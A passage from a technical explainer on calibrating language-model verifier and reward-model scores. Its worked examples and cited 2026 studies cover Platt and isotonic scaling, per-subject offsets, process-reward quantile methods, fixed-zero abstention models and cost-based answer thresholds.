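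Smoothing still requires enough data. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no estimator can recover a squared version of the true ECE from a finite sample without some assumption about the data. Smoothing assumes that accuracy changes gradually with confidence, which is reasonable for most verifiers. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) points out that smoothing also doesn't penalise constant forecasts, so the site still needs the Brier score or AUROC alongside it.

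### Intervals for the test results

Bootstrap intervals show how much a result depends on which questions happened to be in the test set. The site resamples whole questions, as it did to find the standard error of the language model's accuracy, and recomputes the measure on each of about 2,000 resamples. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

To compare two conversions, the site should compute the difference between their Brier scores within each draw. Suppose a new test of 1,000 questions gave the same scores as before, 0.153 for Platt scaling and 0.148 for isotonic regression. Each score would have an interval of about plus or minus 0.013, so the two intervals would overlap almost completely. The interval for the difference would be much narrower, from about 0.002 to 0.008, because both conversions are scored on the same easy and hard questions in each draw. That would be fairly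 strong evidence that isotonic regression is better, though the improvement is small.

A bootstrap interval for calibration error can exclude zero even when the measured error is zero, so such an interval is not proof of miscalibration. In the seven-model experiment described below, a constant forecast at the base rate had a smoothed error of zero, but its bootstrap interval ran from 0.003 to 0.019. This happens because resampling adds noise, which can only increase an error of zero.

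### Checks by subject, difficulty and length

An overall test can miss errors that cancel between groups of questions. Suppose answers with a confidence of 0.82 are right 92% of the time in algebra and 72% of the time in geometry. If the two subjects are equally common among these answers, the reliability diagram shows no error at 0.82, even though the confidence is 10 points too high for geometry.

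For each subject, the site should start by comparing the average confidence with the share correct. This needs no bins, so it works with fewer answers than computing an ECE for each subject. If 100 geometry answers have an average confidence of 0.70 and 61 are correct, the gap is 0.09 with a standard error of about 0.05, so the site should label more answers before changing the curve. If 20 subjects are all calibrated, about one will still show a gap of more than two standard errors by chance. Subjects with enough answers should also get their own reliability diagram, since overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a subject too.

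Calibration is worth checking separately on easy and hard questions, because confidence often changes too little between them. Wang and colleagues tested a language model trained to state its confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The site can measure a question's difficulty by how often other language models answer it correctly. Using the verifier's own score would be circular.

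Answer length is easy to measure and worth checking because a verifier may give a long, detailed solution a high score even when it is wrong. Long and short answers should be compared on questions of similar difficulty, since harder questions usually have longer solutions. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* also matches questions by difficulty when comparing ECE and AUROC between African languages and English.

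These checks can change whether a system is judged ready. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations to predict whether its medical answers are correct. It tested four language models on four styles of writing, including textbook prose and clinical notes. Platt scaling cut the average ECE from 0.341 to 0.135, but only one of the 16 combinations fell below the paper's target of 0.05.

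### Platt scaling applied to seven models

A large experiment by Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), reported in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, shows the difference between fixing probabilities and improving discrimination. They gave language models the results of up to 16 biology experiments and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. The test had 2,000 hypotheses from each of three fields (drug effects on cancer cells, gene dependency in cancer, and human genetics). Half were true, so always answering 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25.

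Four of the seven systems had no training on this task: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, and the open model Qwen3 with and without written reasoning. Igoe and colleagues trained the other three, named Ibis0, from Qwen3 using the Brier score or log loss. They applied cross-fitted Platt scaling to all seven systems, separately in each field, and measured calibration with their own smoothed error.

| Model | Calibration error, before and after | Brier score, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
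|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.310 → 0.060 | 0.334 → 0.232 | 0.661 → 0.658 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.270 → 0.028 | 0.297 → 0.215 | 0.704 → 0.703 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.260 → 0.024 | 0.288 → 0.206 | 0.737 → 0.736 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.239 → 0.031 | 0.277 → 0.200 | 0.752 → 0.751 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.032 → 0.017 | 0.193 → 0.192 | 0.773 → 0.772 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.033 → 0.026 | 0.207 → 0.206 | 0.733 → 0.733 |
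| Ibis0, classifier | 0.066 → 0.021 | 0.177 → 0.171 | 0.820 → 0.819 |

Calibration error fell by a factor of 5 to 11 for the four untrained systems and 1.3 to 3 for the Ibis0 models, which had less error to correct. Before the correction, all four untrained systems had worse Brier scores than a constant prediction of 0.5, even though they could distinguish true hypotheses from false ones to some extent; afterwards, all four had better ones. AUROC changed by at most 0.003, and only because the correction used slightly different curves for the two halves of the data.

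After the correction, GPT-5.6-sol was about as well calibrated as the best Ibis0 models, but the Ibis0 classifier still had a clearly better Brier score. The classifier had higher resolution (0.080 compared with 0.045), which Platt scaling cannot increase.

The improvement also varied by field, which the averages don't show. For Claude Opus 5, the error fell from 0.332 to 0.016 on drug effects but only from 0.079 to 0.053 on genetics. These systems were judging hypotheses instead of scoring answers to questions, so the sizes of the improvements may not carry over to a verifier. AUROC will still be stable for a verifier, because the map is increasing.

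*Pinocchio* (2026), which estimates how likely a language model's responses are to be correct, reports a similar result with far fewer labels. On subjects absent from its training data, Platt scaling with about 100 labels cut ECE from 0.271 to 0.050. AUROC was lower on those subjects than on familiar ones, and recalibration did not restore it.

### Reward models for software engineering

Judging a verifier by how much it improves best-of-N, as developers often do, can miss large differences in calibration. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models that score an AI agent's attempts to fix bugs in real software. Choosing the highest-scoring attempt raised the share of bugs fixed by 4.7 percentage points with the first model and 4.5 with the second. But the first model was better at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones (AUROC of 0.764 versus 0.669) and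 was better calibrated (ECE of 0.077 versus 0.210).

When Shum and colleagues used the scores as rewards to train an agent, the agent improved steadily with the first reward model, but training with the second became unstable and collapsed. Unlike best-of-N, which depends only on which attempt scores highest, this kind of training uses the score of every attempt. The second model was worse in both discrimination and calibration, so the comparison can't show which weakness caused the collapse.

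A further experiment by Shum and colleagues separates the measures more clearly. They trained reward models on different ratios of successful to failed attempts, with the total number of attempts fixed. They then tested these reward models on 32 attempts by the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Max at each of 500 bugs.

| Successes to failures in training | AUROC | ECE | Bugs fixed, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
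| 2 : 1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1 : 1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1 : 2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1 : 4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1 : 8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

The reward model with the most bugs fixed had an ECE of 0.299, more than twice that of the best-calibrated one. The reward models differ by at most 12 bugs fixed out of 500, so their order in the last column may be partly luck. ECE varies much more, probably because most of these training ratios have a far larger share of failures than the test does. Qwen3-Coder-Max fixes about two thirds of the bugs in a single attempt, so a reward model trained mostly on failures will tend to give scores that are too low. Platt scaling could correct much of that error by shifting the log-odds, but the AUROC gap between the first two reward models would remain.

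### What an evaluator should ask to see

- The number of test questions, where they came from, and confirmation that none of them helped to train the verifier or fit the map.
- A reliability diagram with error bars and the number of answers at each confidence level, drawn from answers the system would actually return.
- The Brier score and log loss next to those of a constant forecast at the base rate.
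- AUROC over all answers and within each question.
- Calibration error with the bins or smoothing method stated, and the value that perfectly calibrated confidences would get on a test set of the same size.
- Intervals from resampling whole questions, with paired differences wherever the developer claims that one method beats another.
- Average confidence and share correct by subject, difficulty and answer length, including the groups with poor results.

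## When one curve does not fit every question

Suppose the homework site's 1,000 calibration questions are half algebra and half geometry, with 100 of each at every energy. The isotonic map takes only the energy as input, so it gives both subjects the same confidence at each energy.

| Energy | Confidence from the map | Algebra, share correct | Geometry, share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
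| −2 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

The map's ECE on these answers is still zero, although its confidence is too low for algebra and too high for geometry in every row. Overall, 74% of the algebra answers and 54% of the geometry answers are correct, while the average confidence is 0.64 for both.

### Why no function of the score can fix this

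A calibration map gives the same probability to every answer with the same energy. After ideal pairwise training, an answer's energy is minus its log-odds of being correct, plus an offset c(X) that depends on the question X and that training does not determine. An answer with energy −2 therefore has log-odds of c(X) + 2. If the offset is 2, the answer is correct with probability σ(4) = 0.98. If the offset is −2, the probability is σ(0) = 0.50.

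When both kinds of question are equally common among answers with energy −2, the best possible map gives 0.74. That is 0.24 too low for half of these answers and 0.24 too high for the rest. More labels would only make the estimate of 0.74 more precise, and a more flexible curve would still have to give one value at −2.

The site can reduce the error by giving the map a second input that differs between the two kinds of question. It could also retrain part of the verifier or build a verifier whose energies have a fixed reference point, but both take more work.

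### Calibration within groups

A confidence estimate is calibrated within groups if

P(correct | confidence = p, group = g) = p

for every confidence p and every group g. A cheap way to approach this for algebra and geometry is to keep the isotonic curve and add one number per subject to its log-odds. If the curve gives q, the new confidence is

σ(log(q / (1 − q)) + b),

where b depends on the subject. Minimising the log loss gives b = 0.69 for algebra and b = −0.62 for geometry. An answer with energy −2 now gets 0.90 in algebra and 0.71 in geometry, and every confidence is within 0.04 of the observed share.

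The Brier score falls from 0.148 to 0.138. No function of the energy alone could do better than 0.1479 on these answers, so nearly all the improvement comes from knowing the subject. The ranking of the answers also changes slightly, which affects which questions a selective system answers.

Fitting a separate curve for each subject would need a full set of labels for each one. Fitting a single offset per subject needs far fewer, but with 50 labels like these, the offset's standard error is still about 0.4 in log-odds, enough to move a confidence of 0.82 down to 0.76 or up to 0.87. A penalty that pulls each offset towards zero limits the effect of this error on subjects with few labels.

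Groups often overlap, since a question can be geometry, hard and long at once. Multicalibration means calibration on many overlapping groups. The usual procedure finds a group and a confidence level where the gap between confidence and accuracy is larger than chance would explain, shifts those confidences by the gap, and repeats. Each shift lowers the Brier score by the share of answers affected times the squared gap. Shifting the geometry answers at 0.82 down to 0.72 affects 20% of all answers and lowers the score by 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002. The score can't fall below zero, so the search must end, but with small groups many of its steps can fit noise. The site should confirm each shift on labels that it didn't use to find the gap.

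The site can easily record a question's subject, but it doesn't know how hard a new question is when a student asks it, so it has to estimate difficulty from something it can observe.

### Using the other candidates

A site that samples 16 answers to a question already has 15 other scores to compare each answer's score with. Three simple inputs capture this comparison: the score's rank, its gap to the best score, and its standardised value (the score minus the pool's average, divided by the pool's standard deviation). Adding the same offset to every energy in the pool changes none of them.

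They also discard any information in the overall level of the scores. A pool with energies −3 and −1 has the same ranks, gaps and standardised scores as one with energies 2 and 4, even if every answer in the second pool is wrong. The map should therefore keep the raw score as an input too, and fitting it to the labels will determine how much weight each input gets.

In *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition*, Junias and Pacheco (2026) fit such a map and call it relative calibration. Their questions have compound options, such as "a marker AND chalk" for what to write with on a whiteboard. A small Llama model judges each simple answer by choosing between two statements, "the answer fits" and "the answer doesn't fit". The score is the probability the model gives to the first statement. A logistic regression then takes the score's log-odds, standardised value, rank and gap to the highest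 score. The table gives the results on a commonsense test and a reading-comprehension test.

| Method | Commonsense, Brier score | Commonsense, log loss | Reading, Brier score | Reading, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.192 | 0.637 | 0.190 | 0.814 |
| Platt scaling | 0.168 | 0.508 | 0.149 | 0.457 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.168 | 0.515 | 0.148 | 0.453 |
| Relative calibration | 0.146 | 0.457 | 0.145 | 0.444 |

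The extra inputs nearly doubled the gain from Platt scaling on the commonsense questions but added almost nothing on the reading questions. The tests may also favour relative scores, because exactly one compound option is valid for each question, which limits how many of the simple answers can be right. On the homework site, by contrast, all 16 candidates can be wrong.

Two of the inputs, rank and gap to the best score, are also useless for the answer that the site returns, because under best-of-N the winner always has rank 1 and a gap of zero. Its lead over the runner-up and the pool's average score would be more informative. Zhuang and colleagues used the average score in their map for winners.

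Agreement among the candidates is another good input. If 14 of 16 samples reach the same final answer, the question is probably easy for the language model, though samples can share a mistake. Using votes to choose the answer is riskier than adding the vote count to a fitted map. In one example from Kim and colleagues, a verifier gave its highest score to the only correct solution among 16, but weighting the scores by votes pushed that solution down because no other sample reached the same answer.

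Kim and colleagues train a verifier to use the whole pool of candidates instead of a few chosen statistics. Their multi-sequence verifier takes the hidden states (internal vectors) that the language model computed while writing each final answer. A single transformer layer simultaneously combines these vectors across all candidates, within each candidate, and among candidates with equivalent answers. The verifier also receives the share of candidates that agree with each answer, and it averages the logits of equivalent answers so that they get the same confidence. Training uses cross-entropy on correctness labels.

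On AIME problems, the version that reads 64 candidates had about half the Brier score of a small network that scores each answer alone. The gain seems to come from reading the other candidates, because the same architecture did no better than the small network when it was trained and tested on one answer at a time. The result also held for another language model, Llama 3.2 1B, where the Brier score on MATH fell from 0.132 for the best single-answer verifier to 0.057.

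The verifier doesn't depend much on an accurate test of whether two answers are equivalent. When Kim and colleagues replaced that test with coin flips during both training and evaluation, best-of-64 accuracy on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, fell only from 34.8% to 33.6%. Weighted voting with the small network fell further, from 32.1% to 24.6%. Most of the useful information therefore seems to come from the hidden states rather than from explicit vote counts.

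Scoring 16 candidates takes about 0.006 seconds, so the method adds little computing time to a system that already samples many answers. However, gains were clear only with 16 or more candidates, and every experiment was on mathematics. The site would also need the language model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to closed models usually don't provide.

### Retraining the verifier on success rates

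A sampling budget has to be set from the question alone or from a half-written solution, before the language model has produced other candidates to compare. Park and colleagues therefore adjust the verifier itself, so that its output can depend on anything in the text, including the topic and how far the solution has progressed.

They took 500 questions from the MATH training set and had a language model write eight solutions to each. They labeled each step with the success rate of eight completions by the same model. With ten steps per solution, this comes to 320,000 completions. They repeated the process for six language models and adjusted the verifier separately for each one, so it can give a weak model lower scores than a strong one.

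The verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, originally returned one probability. Park and colleagues replaced its output layer with one that estimates the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success rate. They set the new layer's starting weights so that all three outputs equalled the original score. They also tuned part of the network below the output layer with low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to frozen weight matrices.

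The loss for the percentile β, given a prediction r and an observed success rate p, is

β · max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − p).

For the 10th percentile, β is 0.1, so the loss for a prediction that is too high is nine times the loss for one that is too low by the same amount. Raising r slightly increases the loss in proportion to 1 − β for each label below r and reduces it in proportion to β for each label above r. These changes balance when a fraction β of the labels lies below r, which is the definition of the percentile.

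The 50th percentile, or median, which Park and colleagues use as their point estimate, can differ from the average success rate. If two thirds of similar half-written solutions never succeed and the rest succeed 90% of the time, the median is 0 but the average is 0.3. Someone who wants the chance that the next completion is correct needs the average. The difference matters most on hard questions, where many success rates are zero.

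#### Calibration error on MATH500 and AIME

The table gives the ECE before and after retraining. AIME here means the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 contests, which are much harder than the MATH questions used for training. R1-Llama and R1-Qwen are versions of Llama and Qwen that DeepSeek trained on solutions from its reasoning model R1.

| Language model | MATH500, before and after | AIME, before and after |
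|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.236 → 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.237 → 0.152 | 0.284 → 0.078 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.155 → 0.141 | 0.401 → 0.087 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.355 → 0.098 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 0.131 → 0.091 | 0.476 → 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.508 → 0.069 |

The improvement is much larger on AIME, even though all the training questions came from MATH. The result for Llama 3.2 1B is less impressive than it looks, because that model solves only 0.4% of AIME problems in a single attempt, and a verifier that always predicted zero would also have a very low ECE.

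A second measure in the same experiment weights every bin equally, however few predictions it holds. On AIME, this measure fell from 0.37 to 0.13 for R1-Qwen 7B but only from 0.46 to 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B. On MATH500, it rose slightly for two of the six models. Much of the low ECE on AIME therefore comes from the many half-written solutions that were going to fail, and the rarer high scores remained unreliable for some models.

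Park and colleagues compared their method with temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning. These three simpler methods worked fairly well on MATH500 for weak models such as Llama 3.2 1B, whose raw scores were too high almost everywhere, but they mostly failed on AIME. A curve fitted to MATH questions maps a score of, say, 0.9 to the success rate at that score on MATH. It gives the same probability on AIME, where the success rate at that score is much lower.

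#### The sampling-budget experiment

The budget experiment shows how little the raw scores change between easy and hard tests. When the target probability of at least one correct attempt is 0.99, the budget formula gives a question a single attempt only if the verifier's score is at least 0.99. For all six language models, the raw scores led to an average of 1.04 attempts per question on MATH500 and 1.25 on AIME. But R1-Qwen 7B solves 75.6% of MATH500 problems in a single attempt and 14.1% of AIME problems.

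| Language model and test | One attempt | Best of 64 | Budget from raw scores | Budget after retraining | Share of the 64 attempts used after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH500 | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% |
| R1-Qwen 7B, MATH500 | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, AIME | 8.9% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 18.9% | 91% |
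| R1-Qwen 7B, AIME | 14.1% | 26.7% | 14.3% | 18.0% | 96% |

Budgets from the raw scores again lost nearly all the benefit of best-of-N. Budgets from the retrained verifier recovered most of it on MATH500 with about a quarter to a third of the attempts. Both versions used the original scores to choose among the sampled answers, so the difference comes from the budgets.

On AIME, the retrained verifier gave most questions nearly the full budget because success rates were low, so calibration saved little computation there. The AIME accuracies are also noisy. Qwen 2.5 7B appears to do better with 91% of the attempts than with all of them, while R1-Qwen 7B appears to lose 8.7 points, or about five of the 60 questions, with 4% fewer attempts.

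Park and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the chance of finding a correct answer. If the predicted 10th percentile is below the true success rate nine times out of ten, that chance is at least 0.99 × 0.9, or 89%. The proof assumes that the number of attempts is unlimited, that new questions resemble the calibration questions, and that the verifier always recognises a correct answer. Real verifiers sometimes miss correct answers, and AIME doesn't resemble MATH closely enough to meet the second assumption.

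### Two later methods for process reward models

With three separately predicted percentiles, a user who later wants the 25th has to retrain, and the predicted 30th percentile can be higher than the 40th. Ma and colleagues avoid both problems by learning the whole range of percentiles at once. They use optimal transport, a method for turning one probability distribution into another while moving probability as little as possible. In one dimension, the optimal plan preserves order, so the learned function can never give a higher percentile a lower value. The function takes the verifier's hidden states as input, so it can differ from question to question.

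Using the whole distribution also changes the number of attempts to budget. Suppose a question's success probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The average is 0.5, for which the usual formula gives 7 attempts to reach a 0.99 chance of at least one success. But if the true value is 0.1, all 7 attempts will fail 48% of the time. Ma and colleagues instead average the chance of success over the distribution and choose the smallest number of attempts for which this average reaches 0.99, which is 38 in this example.

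With the same Qwen verifier, their method cut ECE by an average of 70% on MATH500 and 52% on AIME, compared with 47% and 25% for their quantile-regression baseline. But for Qwen 2.5 1.5B on MATH500, the baseline had a lower ECE than their method, 0.048 compared with 0.131. With a different verifier, ReasonEval-7B, their correction worsened the Brier score for Qwen 2.5 7B's MATH500 solutions from 0.143 with the raw scores to 0.216.

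These comparisons don't establish that optimal transport beats the method of Park and colleagues. The baseline was a single linear layer on fixed hidden states, without the adapters. It also used the median as its point estimate, while the new method used the average. The MATH500 figures include questions from the training data. On AIME, R1-Qwen 7B had an ECE of 0.42 with the new method, compared with 0.07 in the original experiment. The raw scores had different errors in the two experiments, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but they give no evidence of an advantage for the newer method.

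*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of a wrong score. The verifier may misjudge the success rate of the language model that produced its training labels, and the model it later scores may have a different success rate from the same point. Suppose a verifier trained on labels from a strong model gives a half-written proof a score of 0.85. The strong model would finish the proof 90% of the time, and a weak model would finish it 30% of the time. When the weak model is writing, the score is 55 percentage points too high. The verifier's error about the strong model contributes −5 points, and the change of model contributes 60.

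Their verifier has 20 output layers, each making its own prediction. A small extra network weights these predictions for each half-written solution, based on which layers predicted the success counts best on held-out data. A second adjustment then multiplies each weight by e^(−r/0.05), where r is that layer's prediction, which strongly favours low predictions. If two layers with equal weights predict 0.9 and 0.7, the adjusted average is 0.704 instead of 0.8.

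Qiao and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions about images, using 16 completions to label each partial solution. They built their own version of Park's quantile regression and calibrated all the methods on the same data.

| Method | Average ECE | Average Brier score | Accuracy, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.290 | 0.260 | 54.5% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.280 | 0.237 | 55.1% |
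| Histogram binning | 0.297 | 0.279 | 54.4% |
| Quantile regression | 0.187 | 0.167 | 56.0% |
| Weighted output layers | 0.126 | 0.123 | 56.8% |

This is better evidence of an improvement than the optimal-transport comparison, since the baseline follows Park's published code and adjusts the verifier itself. The baseline is still a reimplementation for a different kind of question. The preference for low predictions is a drawback if the scores are already too low, because the adjustment can only lower them further. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the right strength varies between datasets. The homework site would have to choose the strength using labelled answers from its own language model.

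### Giving the energy a fixed zero

All these methods start with a verifier whose scores may have no fixed meaning, then correct those scores. Marín instead builds a fixed reference point into the model, ZeroPoint. The model takes a text and a short list of options, such as a customer's message and the support queues that might handle it, and selects one option, or none if none fits.

For each option, the network computes a depth a, which is never negative, and the option's energy is −a. The decision that no option fits, which Marín calls the empty answer, has energy zero for every text. An offset can no longer be added to all the energies without consequences, because the empty answer would have to move as well. The probability of an option with depth a is

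(e^(a/T) − 1) / (e^b + Σ (e^(a′/T) − 1)),

where the sum covers the depths a′ of all the options, and the empty answer gets e^b divided by the same total. T and b are two trained numbers that are the same for every text. In the released model, T is 0.258 and b is 4.52.

Two lists show how this differs from an ordinary softmax over the options:

| Depths of the two options | Softmax, better option | ZeroPoint, better option | ZeroPoint, empty answer |
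|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.93 |

Unlike the softmax, ZeroPoint also compares both options with the fixed zero. An option beats the empty answer only if it is deeper than T log(1 + e^b), about 1.17, and this threshold is the same for every list.

Subtracting 1 in the formula gives no weight to an option with zero depth, so adding irrelevant options to a list doesn't make the empty answer less likely. In practice, depths never reach exactly zero, so the weights of many shallow options can still add up. When no option was correct, their total weight exceeded that of the empty answer in 22% of cases.

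The network learned what zero depth means from its training data. Marín removed the correct option from 30% of the 76,211 training lists and made the empty answer the target. The only ways to lower the loss on such a list are to make every option shallower or to raise b, which affects all lists equally. After training, Marín applied a post-hoc calibration much like Platt scaling, refitting only T and b on 982 held-out lists. This reduced the ECE on another held-out set from 3.7% to 1.7%.

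#### The fixed zero or the training data

ZeroPoint differs from a softmax in both its formula and its training lists, so Marín ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one part at a time. All versions used the same frozen network and differed only in the output layer. One version replaced the fixed zero with a learned rejection class, whose score depends on the text. Another was a softmax trained only on lists with a correct option, which abstained when its highest probability fell below a threshold. A decision counts as correct if the model picks the right option when there is one and abstains when there isn't.

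| Output layer | Correct decisions | AUROC for whether any option fits | Confident choice when none fits | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed zero | 69.7% | 0.861 | 5.2% | 15.4% |
| Learned rejection class | 69.6% | 0.859 | 3.9% | 15.1% |
| Softmax with a threshold | 61.3% | 0.711 | 28.9% | 27.1% |

A confident choice here means one with a probability of at least 0.9. The learned rejection class did about as well as the fixed zero, although its formula leaves the offset free. Unlike the softmax, both were trained on lists where no option fits, and this training accounts for most of the gain. A fixed zero alone doesn't produce calibrated probabilities, as the ECE of 15% shows.

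An earlier prototype gives more support to the fixed zero. Marín tested it on support tickets whose correct queue was missing from the list, choosing queues that had never been missing during training. The fixed zero had an AUROC of 0.672, while the learned class had 0.472, no better than guessing. A fixed reference may therefore help in cases the training data didn't cover. But the prototype had a different design, and the later ablation didn't repeat this test.

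ZeroPoint is a small model (89 MB), and its main weakness is choosing the right option. In a separate test of 900 cases, it decided correctly in 53.6%, compared with 60.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59.9% for GPT-6.1 Sol. When no option fitted, Claude Opus 5.5 chose one with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 in 0.9% of cases, compared with 7.8% for ZeroPoint and 26.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol. A model can therefore be good at choosing and still be badly overconfident when every option is wrong.

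The most useful lesson for the homework site is that it could keep the questions that pairwise training skips because every sampled solution is wrong, and train the verifier to choose "none of these" for them. The gain may differ in size from ZeroPoint's, because ZeroPoint chooses among short labels rather than long solutions, but questions with no correct candidate are easy to collect.

### Disagreement among several verifiers

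Several verifiers can score the same answer, and their disagreement may show when the score is unreliable. *Distributional Energy-Based Models for Uncertainty-Aware Structured LLM Reasoning* (Manchingal, Kalia and colleagues, 2026) avoids training five full networks by attaching five different low-rank adapters to one frozen network. Each adapter has its own output layer and learns from a random 80% of the training problems, using the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The average of the five energies ranks the candidates, and their standard deviation measures disagreement.

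The system adds a penalty to the energy for each rule that it can check exactly, such as a travel plan exceeding its budget. It then handles the best candidate in one of three ways:

- If the adapters agree and the candidate breaks no rule, the system accepts it.
- If they disagree moderately or the candidate breaks a rule, the language models write new candidates, with a description of the problem in the prompt.
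- If the disagreement is extreme, the system abstains.

A rule penalty of zero means that the plan satisfies every rule the system checks. The learned energies have no such meaningful zero, because all five adapters train only on pairs. Each adapter can therefore have its own offset for each question, which can make the adapters appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose all five give an answer an energy of −2, so the standard deviation is 0. Adding 0 to all of the first adapter's energies for that question, 1 to the second's, and so on up to 4 for the fifth's would raise the standard deviation to 1.4 without changing any training loss or the ranking of the candidates by average energy.

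The adapters probably have similar offsets because they share a network and much of their training data, but the loss doesn't require this. A safer measure would be the standard deviation, across adapters, of the energy gap between the best candidate and the runner-up, because each adapter's offset cancels in that gap. This would show whether the adapters agree on which answer is better, though both answers could still be wrong.

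Averaging has limits too. Manchingal and colleagues derive an approximate formula for how often the average energy ranks a pair correctly. If each adapter ranks 70% of pairs correctly and the correlation between adapters is 0.5, five adapters get about 71% right, and adding more can't raise that above 73%. Using adapters of different sizes is meant to reduce that correlation.

After training only on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems about short stories, the verifier reached 93.9% accuracy on GSM8K by choosing among candidates from four language models. Selection uses only the average, so this result doesn't show that answers with high disagreement are more often wrong. The homework site could test this by adding the standard deviation as an input to its calibration map. If answers with high disagreement are wrong more often in the labeled data than others with the same average energy, the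 fitted map will lower their confidence. Otherwise the standard deviation's coefficient will be close to zero, and the site can leave it out.

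## What calibration changes when a system may decline to answer

Once each answer has a calibrated confidence, the homework site can decide which answers to show. That depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose a correct answer earns the site 1 point, a wrong one costs it c points, and abstaining earns 0. An answer that is correct with probability p then earns, on average,

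p − c(1 − p)

points. This is above zero when p(1 + c) > c, so the site should answer whenever

p > c / (1 + c).

If a wrong solution does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, c is 4 and the threshold is 0.80. If abstaining also does some harm, the threshold drops. For example, if a teacher has to handle every declined question, and we count that as a loss of half a point, answering is better whenever p − 4(1 − p) > −0.5, which gives a threshold of 0.70.

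*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) runs the same rule backwards to design tests for language models. The examiner picks a threshold t, states it in the instructions, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. A model then scores best by answering only when its chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

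### The risk-coverage curve

The site can also work directly with energies, by showing every answer whose energy is at or below a cut-off. Each cut-off has a coverage and a selective risk, and plotting risk against coverage for every cut-off gives the risk-coverage curve. The running example's curve has five points. The last column is the total payoff on the 1,000 questions when c is 4.

| Highest energy shown | Coverage | Wrong answers shown | Selective risk | Payoff |
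|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 20% | 12 | 6% | 140 |
| −2 | 40% | 52 | 13% | 140 |
| 0 | 60% | 84 | 14% | 180 |
| 2 | 80% | 194 | 24% | −170 |
| 4 | 100% | 360 | 36% | −800 |

A strictly increasing calibration map leaves this curve unchanged. Let s be an answer's score (its negated energy) and m(s) its confidence after the map. A cut-off t on the scores accepts the answers with s ≥ t. Because m is strictly increasing, these are exactly the answers with m(s) ≥ m(t), so a threshold of m(t) on the confidences accepts the same set. Conversely, any confidence threshold that accepts at least one answer accepts the same set as a score cut-off at the lowest accepted score. Coverage and selective risk depend only on which answers are accepted, so the scores and the confidences give the same curve.

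This covers temperature scaling and Platt scaling, but isotonic regression is slightly different because it gives 0.82 to the answers at both −2 and 0. A threshold has to accept both groups or neither, so the point at 40% coverage disappears. That would be a problem if the teachers could handle exactly 600 declined questions, since the site would have to answer the other 400. The site could break the tie with the raw energy, which restores the 40% point and its 13% risk. Choosing among the tied answers at random would give a lower average risk of 12%, but only because the raw energy happens to rank these two groups in the wrong order.

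### Payoffs on the running data

With c = 4, the site shows every answer whose stated confidence is above 0.80. The plain sigmoid gives 0.88 at energy −2 and 0.50 at energy 0, so the site shows 400 answers and earns 140. Platt scaling gives 0.70 at energy 0, so the site shows the same 400 answers and earns the same amount. Temperature scaling gives 0.72 at energy −2, so the site shows only the 200 answers with energy below −2. It still earns 140, because the 200 answers at −2 are right exactly 80% of the time and would add 160 − 4 · 40 = 0.

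Of the four, only isotonic regression shows the answers at energy 0. These answers are right 84% of the time and add 168 − 4 · 32 = 40 points, which brings the total to 180.

The site could have reached 180 without any probabilities, by picking the cut-off with the highest value in the payoff column of the table above. So isotonic regression gains points here by setting a better threshold, without ranking the answers any better. The comparison also favors isotonic regression because, on the answers used for fitting, it matches the best energy cut-off at every possible cost. The extra 40 points are far from certain on new questions, because their standard error is about 26 and a few more mistakes at energy 0 would eliminate them.

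The cost rule also differs from a target for average accuracy. Under the cost rule, an answer is worth showing if its own probability of being correct is above the threshold, even if it lowers the average. The 600 answers that isotonic regression selects are 86% correct overall. Dropping the 400 with confidence 0.82 would raise that to 94%, but the site would lose 40 points.

### What the probabilities are good for

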